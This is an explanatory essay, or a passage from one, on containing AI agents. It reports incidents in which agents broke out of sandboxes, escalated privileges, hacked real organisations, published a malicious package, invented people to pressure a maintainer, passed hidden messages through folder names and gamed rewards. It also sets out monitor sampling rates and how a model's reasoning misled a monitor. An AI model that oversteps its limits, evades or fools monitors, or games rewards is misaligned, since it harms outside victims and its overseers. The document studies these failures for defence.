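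Encryption did not help, because the same access let the intruder decrypt the data. Like the login checks, it protected only against people without valid credentials. The bank had also replaced most Social Security numbers with stand-in codes that needed a separate key, which limited even an intruder with valid credentials. It reported that more than 99% of those numbers stayed safe.

In the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026, the organization had often deliberately let in the party that did the damage.

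### Three flaws in Anthropic's products

Claude Code asks developers whether they trust a folder when they open it, but it used to read the folder's settings before asking, according to Anthropic's May 2026 account of containing Claude. An attacker could put a command in a shared project's settings, and it would run as soon as a colleague opened the project to review a change. Anthropic received reports of three such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026. The developer was authorized and was using the right machine, and the trust question would have worked if it had come in time. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the program wait for an answer before it reads or runs anything from the folder. It now advises other companies to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

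In the February 2026 phishing exercise, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs, even though the login checks were working properly. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. It says the leak would have been stopped by a network rule that blocks the upload regardless of who requests it, or by a file boundary that keeps the keys out of Claude's reach.

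After the exercise, researchers posted the working prompt in the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marker to the thread so that staff would notice if an agent picked up the text, but the marker would not have prevented a second theft.

The third case involved Claude Cowork, the office agent that runs code in a virtual machine. The machine could connect only to approved internet domains, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and an access key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. This happened even though both checks worked correctly. The network filter allowed the traffic because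 the destination was approved, and Anthropic's servers accepted the files because the key was valid.

Anthropic used to treat its list of approved domains as a filter on destinations. It now regards each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that approving a domain approves every function reachable there. A reviewer who approves a list of ten domains with 20 functions each is therefore approving 200 functions. The finance director's list of approved payees would have had the same flaw if it had named banks instead of accounts, because a thief can open an account at a respectable bank.

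To fix the flaw, Anthropic put a checkpoint inside the virtual machine that passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry that machine's own session token. The checkpoint has to be inside the machine because, to the servers, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer. This identity check does contain the agent, because it checks that the request belongs to this session, whereas the servers had checked only that the key belonged to some customer.

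Anthropic also notes that the standard parts of its sandboxes held up in all these products, while the parts it built itself failed. Attackers have had years to expose weaknesses in the standard parts. A company that writes its own filter should probably score it lower in a coverage table than the virtual machine around it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet connection, but it could get the software packages it needed through Artifactory, an internal server that stores packages and fetches new ones from the internet.

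Agents had been misusing the server for weeks. In May, during training, some began leaving notes for each other there, which took no hacking because OpenAI had issued them all the same login. In late June, agents in a cybersecurity test exploited a flaw in how the server renewed credentials to turn that shared login into an administrator login.

OpenAI discovered the unauthorized administrator on July 5, after the server crashed under the agents' activity. It rebuilt the server, removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the flawed renewal route and restricted the requests agents could make. These were sensible repairs, mostly to authentication and authorization. But agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the rebuilt server, about 47 hours after it went online on July 6.

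The network controls worked against the failure they addressed. On July 9 an agent that had taken over its virtual machine tried to connect to the internet directly, and the controls blocked it. It then went through Artifactory, which the controls allowed. The isolation between sandboxes had the same weakness. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned channel between July 7 and 13. Without the shared login, they wrote their messages in the names of folders on the server.

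The agents were looking for answers to the test and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, might have them. They found valid user credentials exposed online, including 14 in one public dataset. They used these to upload files that made Hugging Face's servers disclose their own secrets and, later, run the agents' commands. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling a single program to having administrative access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Hugging Face's login check confirmed that the accounts were real, but it could not detect that the uploaded files were harmful.

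Impossible tasks helped push the agents to break out. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these 22% made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Removing such tasks would have led fewer agents to look for a way out, though it would not have fixed the server.

### Anthropic's unsealed tests

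OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations during tests built by an outside company, Irregular. Each test asked Claude to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

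In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company, took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security firm, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the firm's systems. In a third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real.

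Unlike the agents at OpenAI, which had to defeat a barrier, Claude went through a gap that nobody knew was there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had mostly depended on one layer, the configuration of the test environment. The sentence in the prompt may have looked like another layer, but it was true only if the configuration was right. When the configuration was wrong, the sentence gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the test.

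On July 30 Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. It revised that view in September, when it also disclosed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real, and recklessly put completing the task ahead of avoiding possible harm. Opus 4.7 recognized its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the right name and was reachable from the test network, in effect treating access as authorization. When researchers replayed parts of the run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

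A clear statement of scope would help with some models, but it can't replace a sealed network. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The original search covered 141,006 runs and found attacks in six, about one in 23,500. This is only weak evidence that Claude behaves well with an open connection, because many of the runs may not have had one. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, OpenAI disclosed that Irregular had made the same mistake with some OpenAI models, which then hacked a real target. If so, one supplier's error removed the same safeguard at two competing companies.

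### The UK institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed to download tools and that the institute wanted to test them under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. To match those conditions, it also ran the models with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. A virtual machine separated the agents from the institute's other systems.

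Between July 25 and 28, agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did so in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

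The 21% isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's one in 23,500, because the tasks differed and AISI had misconfigured some prompts so that the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the rules. But the 21% is a better guide to what happens when a persistent model has a hard task and an open connection.

The sandbox protected AISI, as AISI had built it to do. No agent tried to break out, so the incident provides little evidence of how strong the sandbox is. The people at risk were outside it, and it had no rule to protect them. Their own safeguards saved them. A maintainer read the malicious code and rejected it, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

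AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. A coverage table would have gone out of date in the same way, because its score for "the agent will not attack strangers" depended on the model, and AISI was testing new ones. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. In October, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

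### The remedies of August 31

After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It resumed them with a set of practices that it asks all organizations to adopt when they test such models with reduced cyber safeguards.

By default the sandbox has no internet access, and someone verifies this before every evaluation. That addresses the gap at Irregular. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the sandbox had no direct connection but the agents found an indirect one. To address that kind of failure, Anthropic asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close human supervision, before the real runs start. It has also moved its own high-risk cyber tests to stronger isolation. A review of its recent internal tests found several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to harm outside.

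Prompts must now state what is in scope and give boundaries as instructions. If the internet connection is open by mistake, "You do not have internet access" is false, but "You should not access the internet" still makes sense. Testers should also confirm that every task has a solution. A live monitor is to end any run that goes out of scope, and its value depends on how quickly it acts.

By default, Anthropic allows only one outside connection, to the model's own API (the interface through which programs use the model), and the access keys are stored outside the sandbox. But files left Cowork through that same API, with a key that the attacker had supplied. Storing the tester's keys outside the sandbox does not stop an agent from using someone else's, and OpenAI's agents readily found keys that strangers had left exposed. The connection therefore also needs a checkpoint that rejects every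 key except the authorized one, as Cowork now has.

OpenAI made similar changes to its research systems. It now runs high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach. It has also added controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits.

Better models also help, but they aren't enough on their own. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident's test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. At the newer models' rate, an organization that ran the test repeatedly on an open connection should still expect severely harmful actions, though Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

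Anthropic had been tightening access for months before this came out. From April it reduced the number of accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, made internal services verify each other's identity, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says the effort left out evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The work was worth doing to guard against thieves and against models inside Anthropic's own systems, but it had no effect on a test running on another company's machines.

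### Would better identity checks have helped?

Many of these failures arguably came from badly implemented access control. Capital One's program account had too many permissions, OpenAI gave many agents the same login, and the companies that Claude broke into had weak passwords and pages that required no login. OpenAI itself concludes that strong authentication and least privilege (giving each user or program only the permissions it needs) remain as vital as ever. The table shows how much each measure would probably have helped.

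| Incident | Stronger identity checks | Narrower or shorter-lived permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital One | Could have made the credentials harder to steal | Narrower ones would have cut the loss sharply |
| Project settings that ran early | No help | Could have limited what the command did |
| Phished employee | No help | Would have made the stolen keys less useful |
| Files sent through an approved domain | Yes, once the check covered the session | Yes, if they had ruled out uploads to other accounts |
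| Hugging Face | Some help against leaked credentials | Considerable help in slowing the spread |
| Anthropic's July 30 cases | Yes, at victims with weak or missing logins | Some help after each break-in |
| AISI's test | Might have hindered the fake identities | Yes: outsiders could propose code but not approve it |

Narrow permissions have worked best. At Hugging Face, one agent obtained the credentials of a single production machine and could read information about that machine, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another agent took over a program whose account could read the credential for an access management tool, and from there it listed about 54 further destinations. Both agents had valid credentials, and the permissions attached determined what they could do next. Similarly, in AISI's case, anyone could suggest a change to the project, but only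 a maintainer could accept one.

Short credential lifetimes protect against old leaks but do little against a fast attacker. The 14 user tokens in the public dataset would have been useless if they had expired. But on July 11 an agent made a Hugging Face server disclose its secrets at 04:38, and by 05:04 the production credentials were on the agents' message board. A credential that lasted an hour would still have been valid. Capital One's intruder used a type of cloud credential that already expires within hours. Expiry also doesn't help when the attacker can make new credentials. Agents at OpenAI stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its access tokens, and on July 19 agents in another test recovered that key material from the server's storage and issued themselves a new administrator token.

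Stronger identity checks would have kept Claude out of some of its victims' systems, and those companies should have had them. But the checks would not have kept Claude off the internet, and with about 9,000 targets to scan, it needed only one with poor security. They also would not have caught the malicious package. Claude registered a PyPI account with a disposable email address. A stricter registry might have refused the address, but a verified publisher can upload a harmful package too. The security firm's scanner seems to have treated packages as safe to install because they came from PyPI.

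### What authentication adds to containment

Some limits apply to everyone. A network rule that blocks all uploads works equally well against a thief, a deceived agent and a careless employee, without identifying the user. Authentication helps such a rule only by protecting its settings from unauthorized changes.

Other limits depend on who is making the request, so they need authentication to work. Cowork's checkpoint is useless if it can't distinguish its own session token from an attacker's key. A least-privilege rule is also useless if all agents share one login, because the system then has to give every agent whatever permissions any of them needs. In these cases authentication and containment are complements in the economists' sense, since each is more valuable when the other works.

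Authentication also lets an organization withdraw one party's access without disturbing the rest. Cowork gives each session a token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can revoke while the user's own credentials stay valid. If agents share a login, cutting off one cuts off all of them. Revocation limits further loss once someone notices the problem, but it can't bring back files that have already gone.

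A coverage table should therefore count authentication as protection against a misled agent only where another rule uses the agent's identity to restrict what it can do. At the finance director's company, the bank could identify the agent's payments by the agent's certificate. It could have limited those payments to $5,000 a day without restricting the director's own, but nobody had asked it to.

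## Does monitoring prevent harm?

An organization that cannot foresee every misuse of an agent may decide to watch what the agent does. Monitoring prevents a harm only if someone, or some program, observes the act, flags it as harmful and stops it before the damage is done. In terms of time,

time to observe + time to flag + time to stop < time until the damage is done.

Each step can also fail outright, and a failure at any one of them wastes the others.

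### Blocking, alerts and later review

Live blocking makes an action wait until a check has finished. After the July incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking always comes in time if the classifier recognizes the action, but it slows the agent down and sometimes stops legitimate work. A live alert lets the action go ahead while someone decides what to do. In a retrospective review, people or programs read the logs hours or months after the action.

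Suppose a thief needs 20 minutes to copy a customer database, and staff review the logs six hours after the theft begins. By then the thief has been gone for five hours and 40 minutes. If staff instead check the system every six hours, they have a 1 in 18 chance of looking during the theft, and they still need time to react. The same check works far better against an employee who copies a few records every day for a month.

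An organization can also delay the harm. If a bank holds every payment to a new account for 24 hours, a six-hour review leaves plenty of time to cancel a fraudulent one. The hold and the review are complements, because without the review, the hold would only delay the theft by a day.

A fast response does little to prevent harm if discovery is slow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of the company's disclosures, describes an example. In April 2026, contractors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but they had been able to access Mythos Preview for about two weeks, so responding twice as fast would have shortened that period by at most 45 minutes.

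Monitoring that comes too late to stop an act can still deter the next one. Suppose a clerk could steal $1,000 but would lose $50,000 in future pay if caught. If the chance of detection is above 2%, the clerk's expected loss exceeds the gain, even if auditors find the theft months later. Deterrence is weaker against a thief in another country, whom the company cannot punish, and it may not work on AI models at all. When Anthropic questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its July incident, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. This is no evidence that observation would have made the model behave better. Anthropic also had to modify its new classifier before using it in training, to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

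Later review also helps an organization learn. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. After studying the incidents in which Claude broke into companies' systems, Anthropic added tests of this kind, including one that was deliberately misconfigured. These tests may prevent future attacks, but they did not help the companies already affected.

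### Target's unanswered alerts

In November 2013 thieves broke into the network of Target, a large American retailer, apparently with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based largely on press accounts, reconstructs what followed:

- Around November 28, Target's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on one of its servers.
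- On November 30, the thieves installed malware there to carry card data out of the network. Target's monitoring software, made by the company FireEye, raised an urgent alert.
- On December 2, the data began to leave. FireEye raised more alerts around midnight as the thieves updated their malware.
- On December 12, the US Justice Department contacted Target, whose officials testified that they had not known of the breach until then.
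- On December 15, Target confirmed the breach and removed most of the malware.

Target's security staff had about two days between the first FireEye alert and the first loss of data. The software flagged the attack in time, but nobody stopped it. The thieves took details of about 40 million payment cards and personal information on up to 70 million people.

FireEye's software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had turned that function off. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) quotes a Reuters report in which two experts said that the vast majority of FireEye's customers also turned it off, because the software was known for flagging harmless data, and deleting that data could halt email and web traffic. The decision was defensible, but it left Target dependent on someone acting on each alert.

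Responding to alerts is hard when most of them are false. The alert at Target carried only the generic name "malware.binary", and Senate staff thought employees might have dismissed it if the system often raised alarms. Staff at another retailer, Neiman Marcus, ignored almost 60,000 alarms during a breach because they took them for false positives. At ten minutes each, investigating them all would have taken 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work. More detectors would have made this worse unless the company also hired more investigators or found a better way to filter the alarms.

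AI companies have also failed to act on warning signs. In a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) cites OpenAI's admission that an internal team saw its models communicating without permission as early as late May. Nobody escalated this, and the attack on Hugging Face came in July. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

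### Equifax's uninspected traffic

At Equifax, an American company that keeps credit records on consumers, monitoring failed at the detection stage. In 2017 attackers got in through a website for disputing credit records and obtained personal information on at least 145.5 million people. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, lists failure of detection as one of four major factors that let the attackers succeed.

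Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate to decrypt encrypted traffic before inspecting it, and Equifax had let the certificate expire. According to a passage from the GAO's report quoted on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the device then let encrypted traffic through uninspected.

Official accounts differ on how long the certificate had been expired. The GAO says it expired about 10 months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) says that Equifax failed to renew it for 19 months. In either case, the inspection had stopped long before the attackers arrived. The committee also found that Equifax had allowed over 300 certificates to expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

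A device that has stopped inspecting traffic raises no alarms, just like a working device on a safe network. Anthropic's contractor platforms had the same problem when one setting switched off both the classifiers and their logs. If Equifax's device had blocked the traffic it could not inspect, it would have caused an outage, but staff would probably have noticed the expired certificate within hours. Companies that consider such outages unacceptable can instead send a harmless simulated attack through the device every day and check that it raises an alarm.

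Equifax might also have found the attackers without reading their traffic. The Shostack + Friends Blog points out that encryption hides a message's content but not the fact that two systems are communicating, and asks whether the dispute database normally connected to the other databases that the attackers searched. If it didn't, those connections could have served as a warning even with an expired certificate.

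### What a small sample catches

Reading everything that AI agents do is expensive, so companies often check only a sample. If a monitor checks each call to a model with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that it checks at least one of n calls is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

At a sampling rate of 0.2%, a harm that takes 10 calls has about a 2% chance of being sampled at all, while one that takes 1,000 calls has about an 86% chance.

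These rates are realistic. rud.is lists the rates from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers events up to mid-July. The last two columns below show the formula's results for those rates.

| Internal traffic | Share checked | Chance of sampling a 10-call harm | Chance of sampling a 1,000-call harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning from common agent programs | All | 100% | 100% |
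| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% | 86% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% | 18% |

One monitor reads only the model's output, and a second also reads the prompt. About half of the text that passes through agent programs reaches the second monitor. A filter then removes likely false positives and sends about 50 cases a week to human researchers. They can manage that number, but the filter may also discard real problems.

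Even the 86% figure overstates the chance of preventing harm. The monitor has a 63% chance of sampling one of the first 500 calls, so much of the damage may be done before it checks anything. The sampled call must also look harmful on its own. If only one in ten of the 1,000 calls does, the chance of sampling a suspicious one falls from 86% to 18%. If the company samples whole sessions instead of individual calls, the chance of sampling an attack within one session stays at 0.2%, however long the attack is.

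According to rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2%. Anthropic also acknowledged that its monitoring system missed some agent use and that there were simple ways to disable the system. A staff member of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended this later review to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

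### The agent that deleted the jobs

The Risk Report also describes an unmonitored agent. An Anthropic employee gave it an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company neither logged nor automatically reviewed this employee's AI use. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and these also ran unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were missing.

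Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs. But according to rud.is, the company can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. Without monitoring, Anthropic lost the chance to stop the harm and to learn why it happened.

Deleted jobs are easy to notice. If the agent had copied sensitive files instead, every job would have kept running and nobody would have had a reason to investigate. We therefore can't reliably estimate how many incidents went unnoticed from the ones that disrupted work.

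Anthropic now has blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. However, thezvi quotes the company as admitting that its after-the-fact review still does not cover all employees or all use of its most sensitive clusters. The blocking controls are the better protection against a repeat of this incident, since a review would have found the deletion only after it happened.

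### Searching the transcripts afterwards

Anthropic kept transcripts of its cybersecurity tests but generally reviewed only a sample of them, after the tests had finished. It started a full search on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. According to Anthropic, the company stopped all its cyber tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. The search took about a day to find evidence that had been available for about three months.

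The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, the company had an AI agent look for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering transcripts for METR. They contained the fourth incident, from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months.

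Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training environments, the logs of subordinate agents and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

These results are fairly reassuring about the past, and the method was usefully checked by its recovery of all four known cases. But the second scan covered only what the first scan had flagged, so it would have missed any attack that left no recognizable address. The search also came too late to help the victims. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins themselves.

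Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's reply to his questions suggests that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also asks whether anyone collected the test machines' network logs and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. Those logs matter because a connection to a public address is an unusually clear signal when it comes from a machine that should have no internet access. A simple rule could have raised an alarm at the first connection, without anyone having to judge whether Claude meant any harm. Anthropic agrees that real-time monitoring would have helped expose the problem sooner.

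### When a harmful call looks normal

Some harmful acts are hard to find even if someone looks right away. Anthropic describes an agent that reads a document containing hidden instructions and then sends data to an attacker. Afterwards, Anthropic writes, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call". The company therefore prefers to inspect what a tool returns before the agent reads it, although this slows the agent and sometimes misses an attack.

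The finance director's company would have the same problem. Its payment log might record the agent's valid certificate, the supplier's name, a new account number, the sum of $80,000 and "success". The entry would look the same if the supplier had really changed banks. Reading the log more often would not help, because it would not show where the account number came from, which is what distinguishes a theft from a legitimate payment.

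A more detailed log can contain a signal of the attack. If the company also kept the text of each invoice, a reviewer could find the hidden instruction. When Claude Cowork uploaded a user's files with an attacker's key, Anthropic's servers registered only a valid key, but the virtual machine could have recorded that the key was not its own.

A series of requests can also be suspicious when each one looks innocent. rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is one reason Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Keeping the data reduces privacy, and some customers have arranged for Anthropic to keep none of theirs.

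Giving a monitor more information can also mislead it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model had written an argument that its surroundings were simulated, which misled the monitor. The same monitors caught the other incidents. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught this behaviour reliably, but the company built them after the July incidents, so the test is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar attack.

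### Which harms monitoring can stop

The best argument for monitoring is that many harms take repeated attempts, and the monitor has a chance to catch each one. If a monitor catches 5% of attempts and an attacker needs 50, it has a 92% chance of catching at least one. Anthropic's Risk Report bases part of its safety argument on a more formal version of this idea. The calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, but Mythos 5 shows how they might not be. If an argument that gets past the monitor once gets past it every time, repeating it 50 times doesn't raise the chance of detection.

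METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* offers some support. It catalogues cases in which AI agents knowingly went beyond their task or deceived people about what they had done. In 25 of them an agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But METR found no case in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. It concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of these incidents if companies applied it.

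The condition matters because the agent that deleted the jobs at Anthropic had no monitor to disable. An agent that erased the evidence would also be unlikely to appear in a catalogue of known incidents, and monitoring can catch an incident without preventing it. Still, the catalogue is good evidence that many organizations could learn much more about their agents by reading logs they already have.

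Harms that take a long time to prepare give warning. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Before Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, it looked for money to buy a phone number so that it could open an email account. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. A live monitor would have had several chances to end the run before anyone outside was at risk. Once the package was public, ending the run could not protect the systems that had already installed it.

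Detection after the act can also prevent most of the harm if someone can undo what happened. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version saved before the model learned these habits, changed the training environments and resumed, losing three days of training. A review that took a day or two was fast enough because the company had kept the earlier version and had not yet released the model.

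Reviewing actions afterward can prevent much of the harm when an attack is slow or its effects are reversible. A live alert is enough when there are warning signs before the harm and someone is ready to respond. When a single quick act can cause the harm, such as sending out a secret file, monitoring has to block the act before it runs, or the organization needs containment that works without having to recognize the act as harmful.

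A single theft can cause both harm that detection can still limit and harm that it can't undo. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, criminals charged more for fresh batches of card numbers stolen from Target because banks had often not had time to identify and cancel those cards. Earlier detection would have let the banks cancel more cards before anyone used them. But nobody could cancel the stolen names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses of up to 70 million people, so a response was useful for that data only if it came before the data left Target.

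## How a safety case should count its layers

Before a company uses a hazardous system, someone has to judge whether its safeguards together are good enough. A safety case sets out the reasons for that judgement as claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "a deceived agent cannot lose the company more than $5,000 a day". Evidence is what someone has observed, such as the bank refusing all 500 test payments above the limit. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, such as the bank applying the same rule to test payments as to real ones.

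Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues recommend dividing the main claim by hazard. For each hazard, the writer states what would count as dealing with it adequately, then identifies the evidence. This makes clear what each piece of evidence is for, so nobody can use an audit of the login system to support a claim about deceived agents. They also warn that both evidence and argument are usually imperfect. How much the flaws matter depends on how the parts of the argument fit together.

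### All of the steps, or any one of them

Suppose an argument has four parts, each with a 90% chance of being right, and that they are right or wrong independently. If the conclusion needs all four, its chance of being right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 66%.

If any one of the four is enough, the chance is

1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 99.99%.

The conclusion is wrong 34% of the time in the first case and 0.01% of the time in the second, a ratio of more than 3,000 to 1.

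Common causes strengthen an argument that needs every step and weaken an argument from alternatives. If the four parts are always right or wrong together, the conclusion has a 90% chance of being right under either structure. Compared with independent parts, that is an improvement from 66% for the argument that needs every step, but it makes the argument from alternatives a thousand times as likely to fail. If all four alternatives depend on an assumption that is only 95% likely to be true, adding more that depend on it cannot raise confidence above 95%.

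Ordinary prose often hides which structure the writer has in mind. Imagine that the finance director had written: "Payments are protected by secure logins, a list of approved accounts, daily review of unusual payments and the bank's power to recall transfers." If each measure works 90% of the time, a reader could easily take this for four chances to stop a theft, or 99.99% protection. Against a deceived agent, though, the logins do nothing. The review and the recall need each other, since someone has to spot the payment and the bank then has to get the money back, so together they work 81% of the time. The approved list is a real alternative to that pair. The chance that at least one of them works is

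1 − (0.1 × 0.19) = 98.1%.

The thief succeeds in 1.9% of attempts, 190 times as often as the reader would think. The director's sentence is true, but its commas and its "and" don't distinguish between three different relationships, each of which a safety case should state explicitly.

### When more good evidence lowers confidence

Engineers often support a safety claim with two different lines of evidence, hoping that one will hold if the other is flawed. Littlewood and Wright (2007) analysed this approach mathematically in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, using an idealized safety system and a claim about how often it would fail when needed. One line of evidence came from statistical testing and the other from verification, a check that the program meets its written specification. They modelled how the claim, the evidence and the assumptions behind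 the evidence depended on one another.

In one plausible example, the second line cut the doubt left by the first to a third, which would reduce a 10% doubt to about 3%. But Littlewood and Wright also found that adding an entirely favourable second line could leave less confidence than the first line alone.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A team verifies a shutdown program against its specification and is 90% sure it understood the hazard correctly when it wrote that specification. If it did, the program fails once in 2,000 demands, which is good enough. The team also writes an automatic checker for the test results. If the team misunderstood the hazard, the program is unsafe, and the checker checks the wrong output and passes every test.

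The program now passes 1,000 tests in a row. A safe program would do that about 61% of the time, since even a safe one fails occasionally, while the unsafe program with the blind checker would do it every time. The perfect result is therefore more likely if the program is unsafe and the checker is blind, so confidence that the program is safe should fall from 90% to about 85%. After 4,000 perfect tests, it should fall to 55%.

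If people who had studied the hazard separately wrote the checker, the same 1,000 passes would be strong evidence that the program is safe. An unsafe program that failed once in 100 demands would have almost no chance of passing them all, so confidence would rise above 99.99%. The team could also test its own checker by planting known faults in the program.

Littlewood and Wright don't say how often such reversals happen when experts assess real systems. Cases in which the second line adds something, but much less than it seems to, are probably more common. An organization can respond by claiming less. At Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, the safety case for the computerized protection system drew on extensive testing, analysis of the code, and evidence about how the software had been produced. Regulators were not confident enough in a claim of one failure per 10,000 demands, but they were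 willing to accept one per 1,000.

### The Nimrod and the assumption that it was safe

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a very hot air duct.

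The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet between 2001 and 2005. It should have exposed the danger of putting fuel and a hot duct so close together. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved generally assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems handed over its part of the work with about 40% of the hazards still open and about 30% unclassified.

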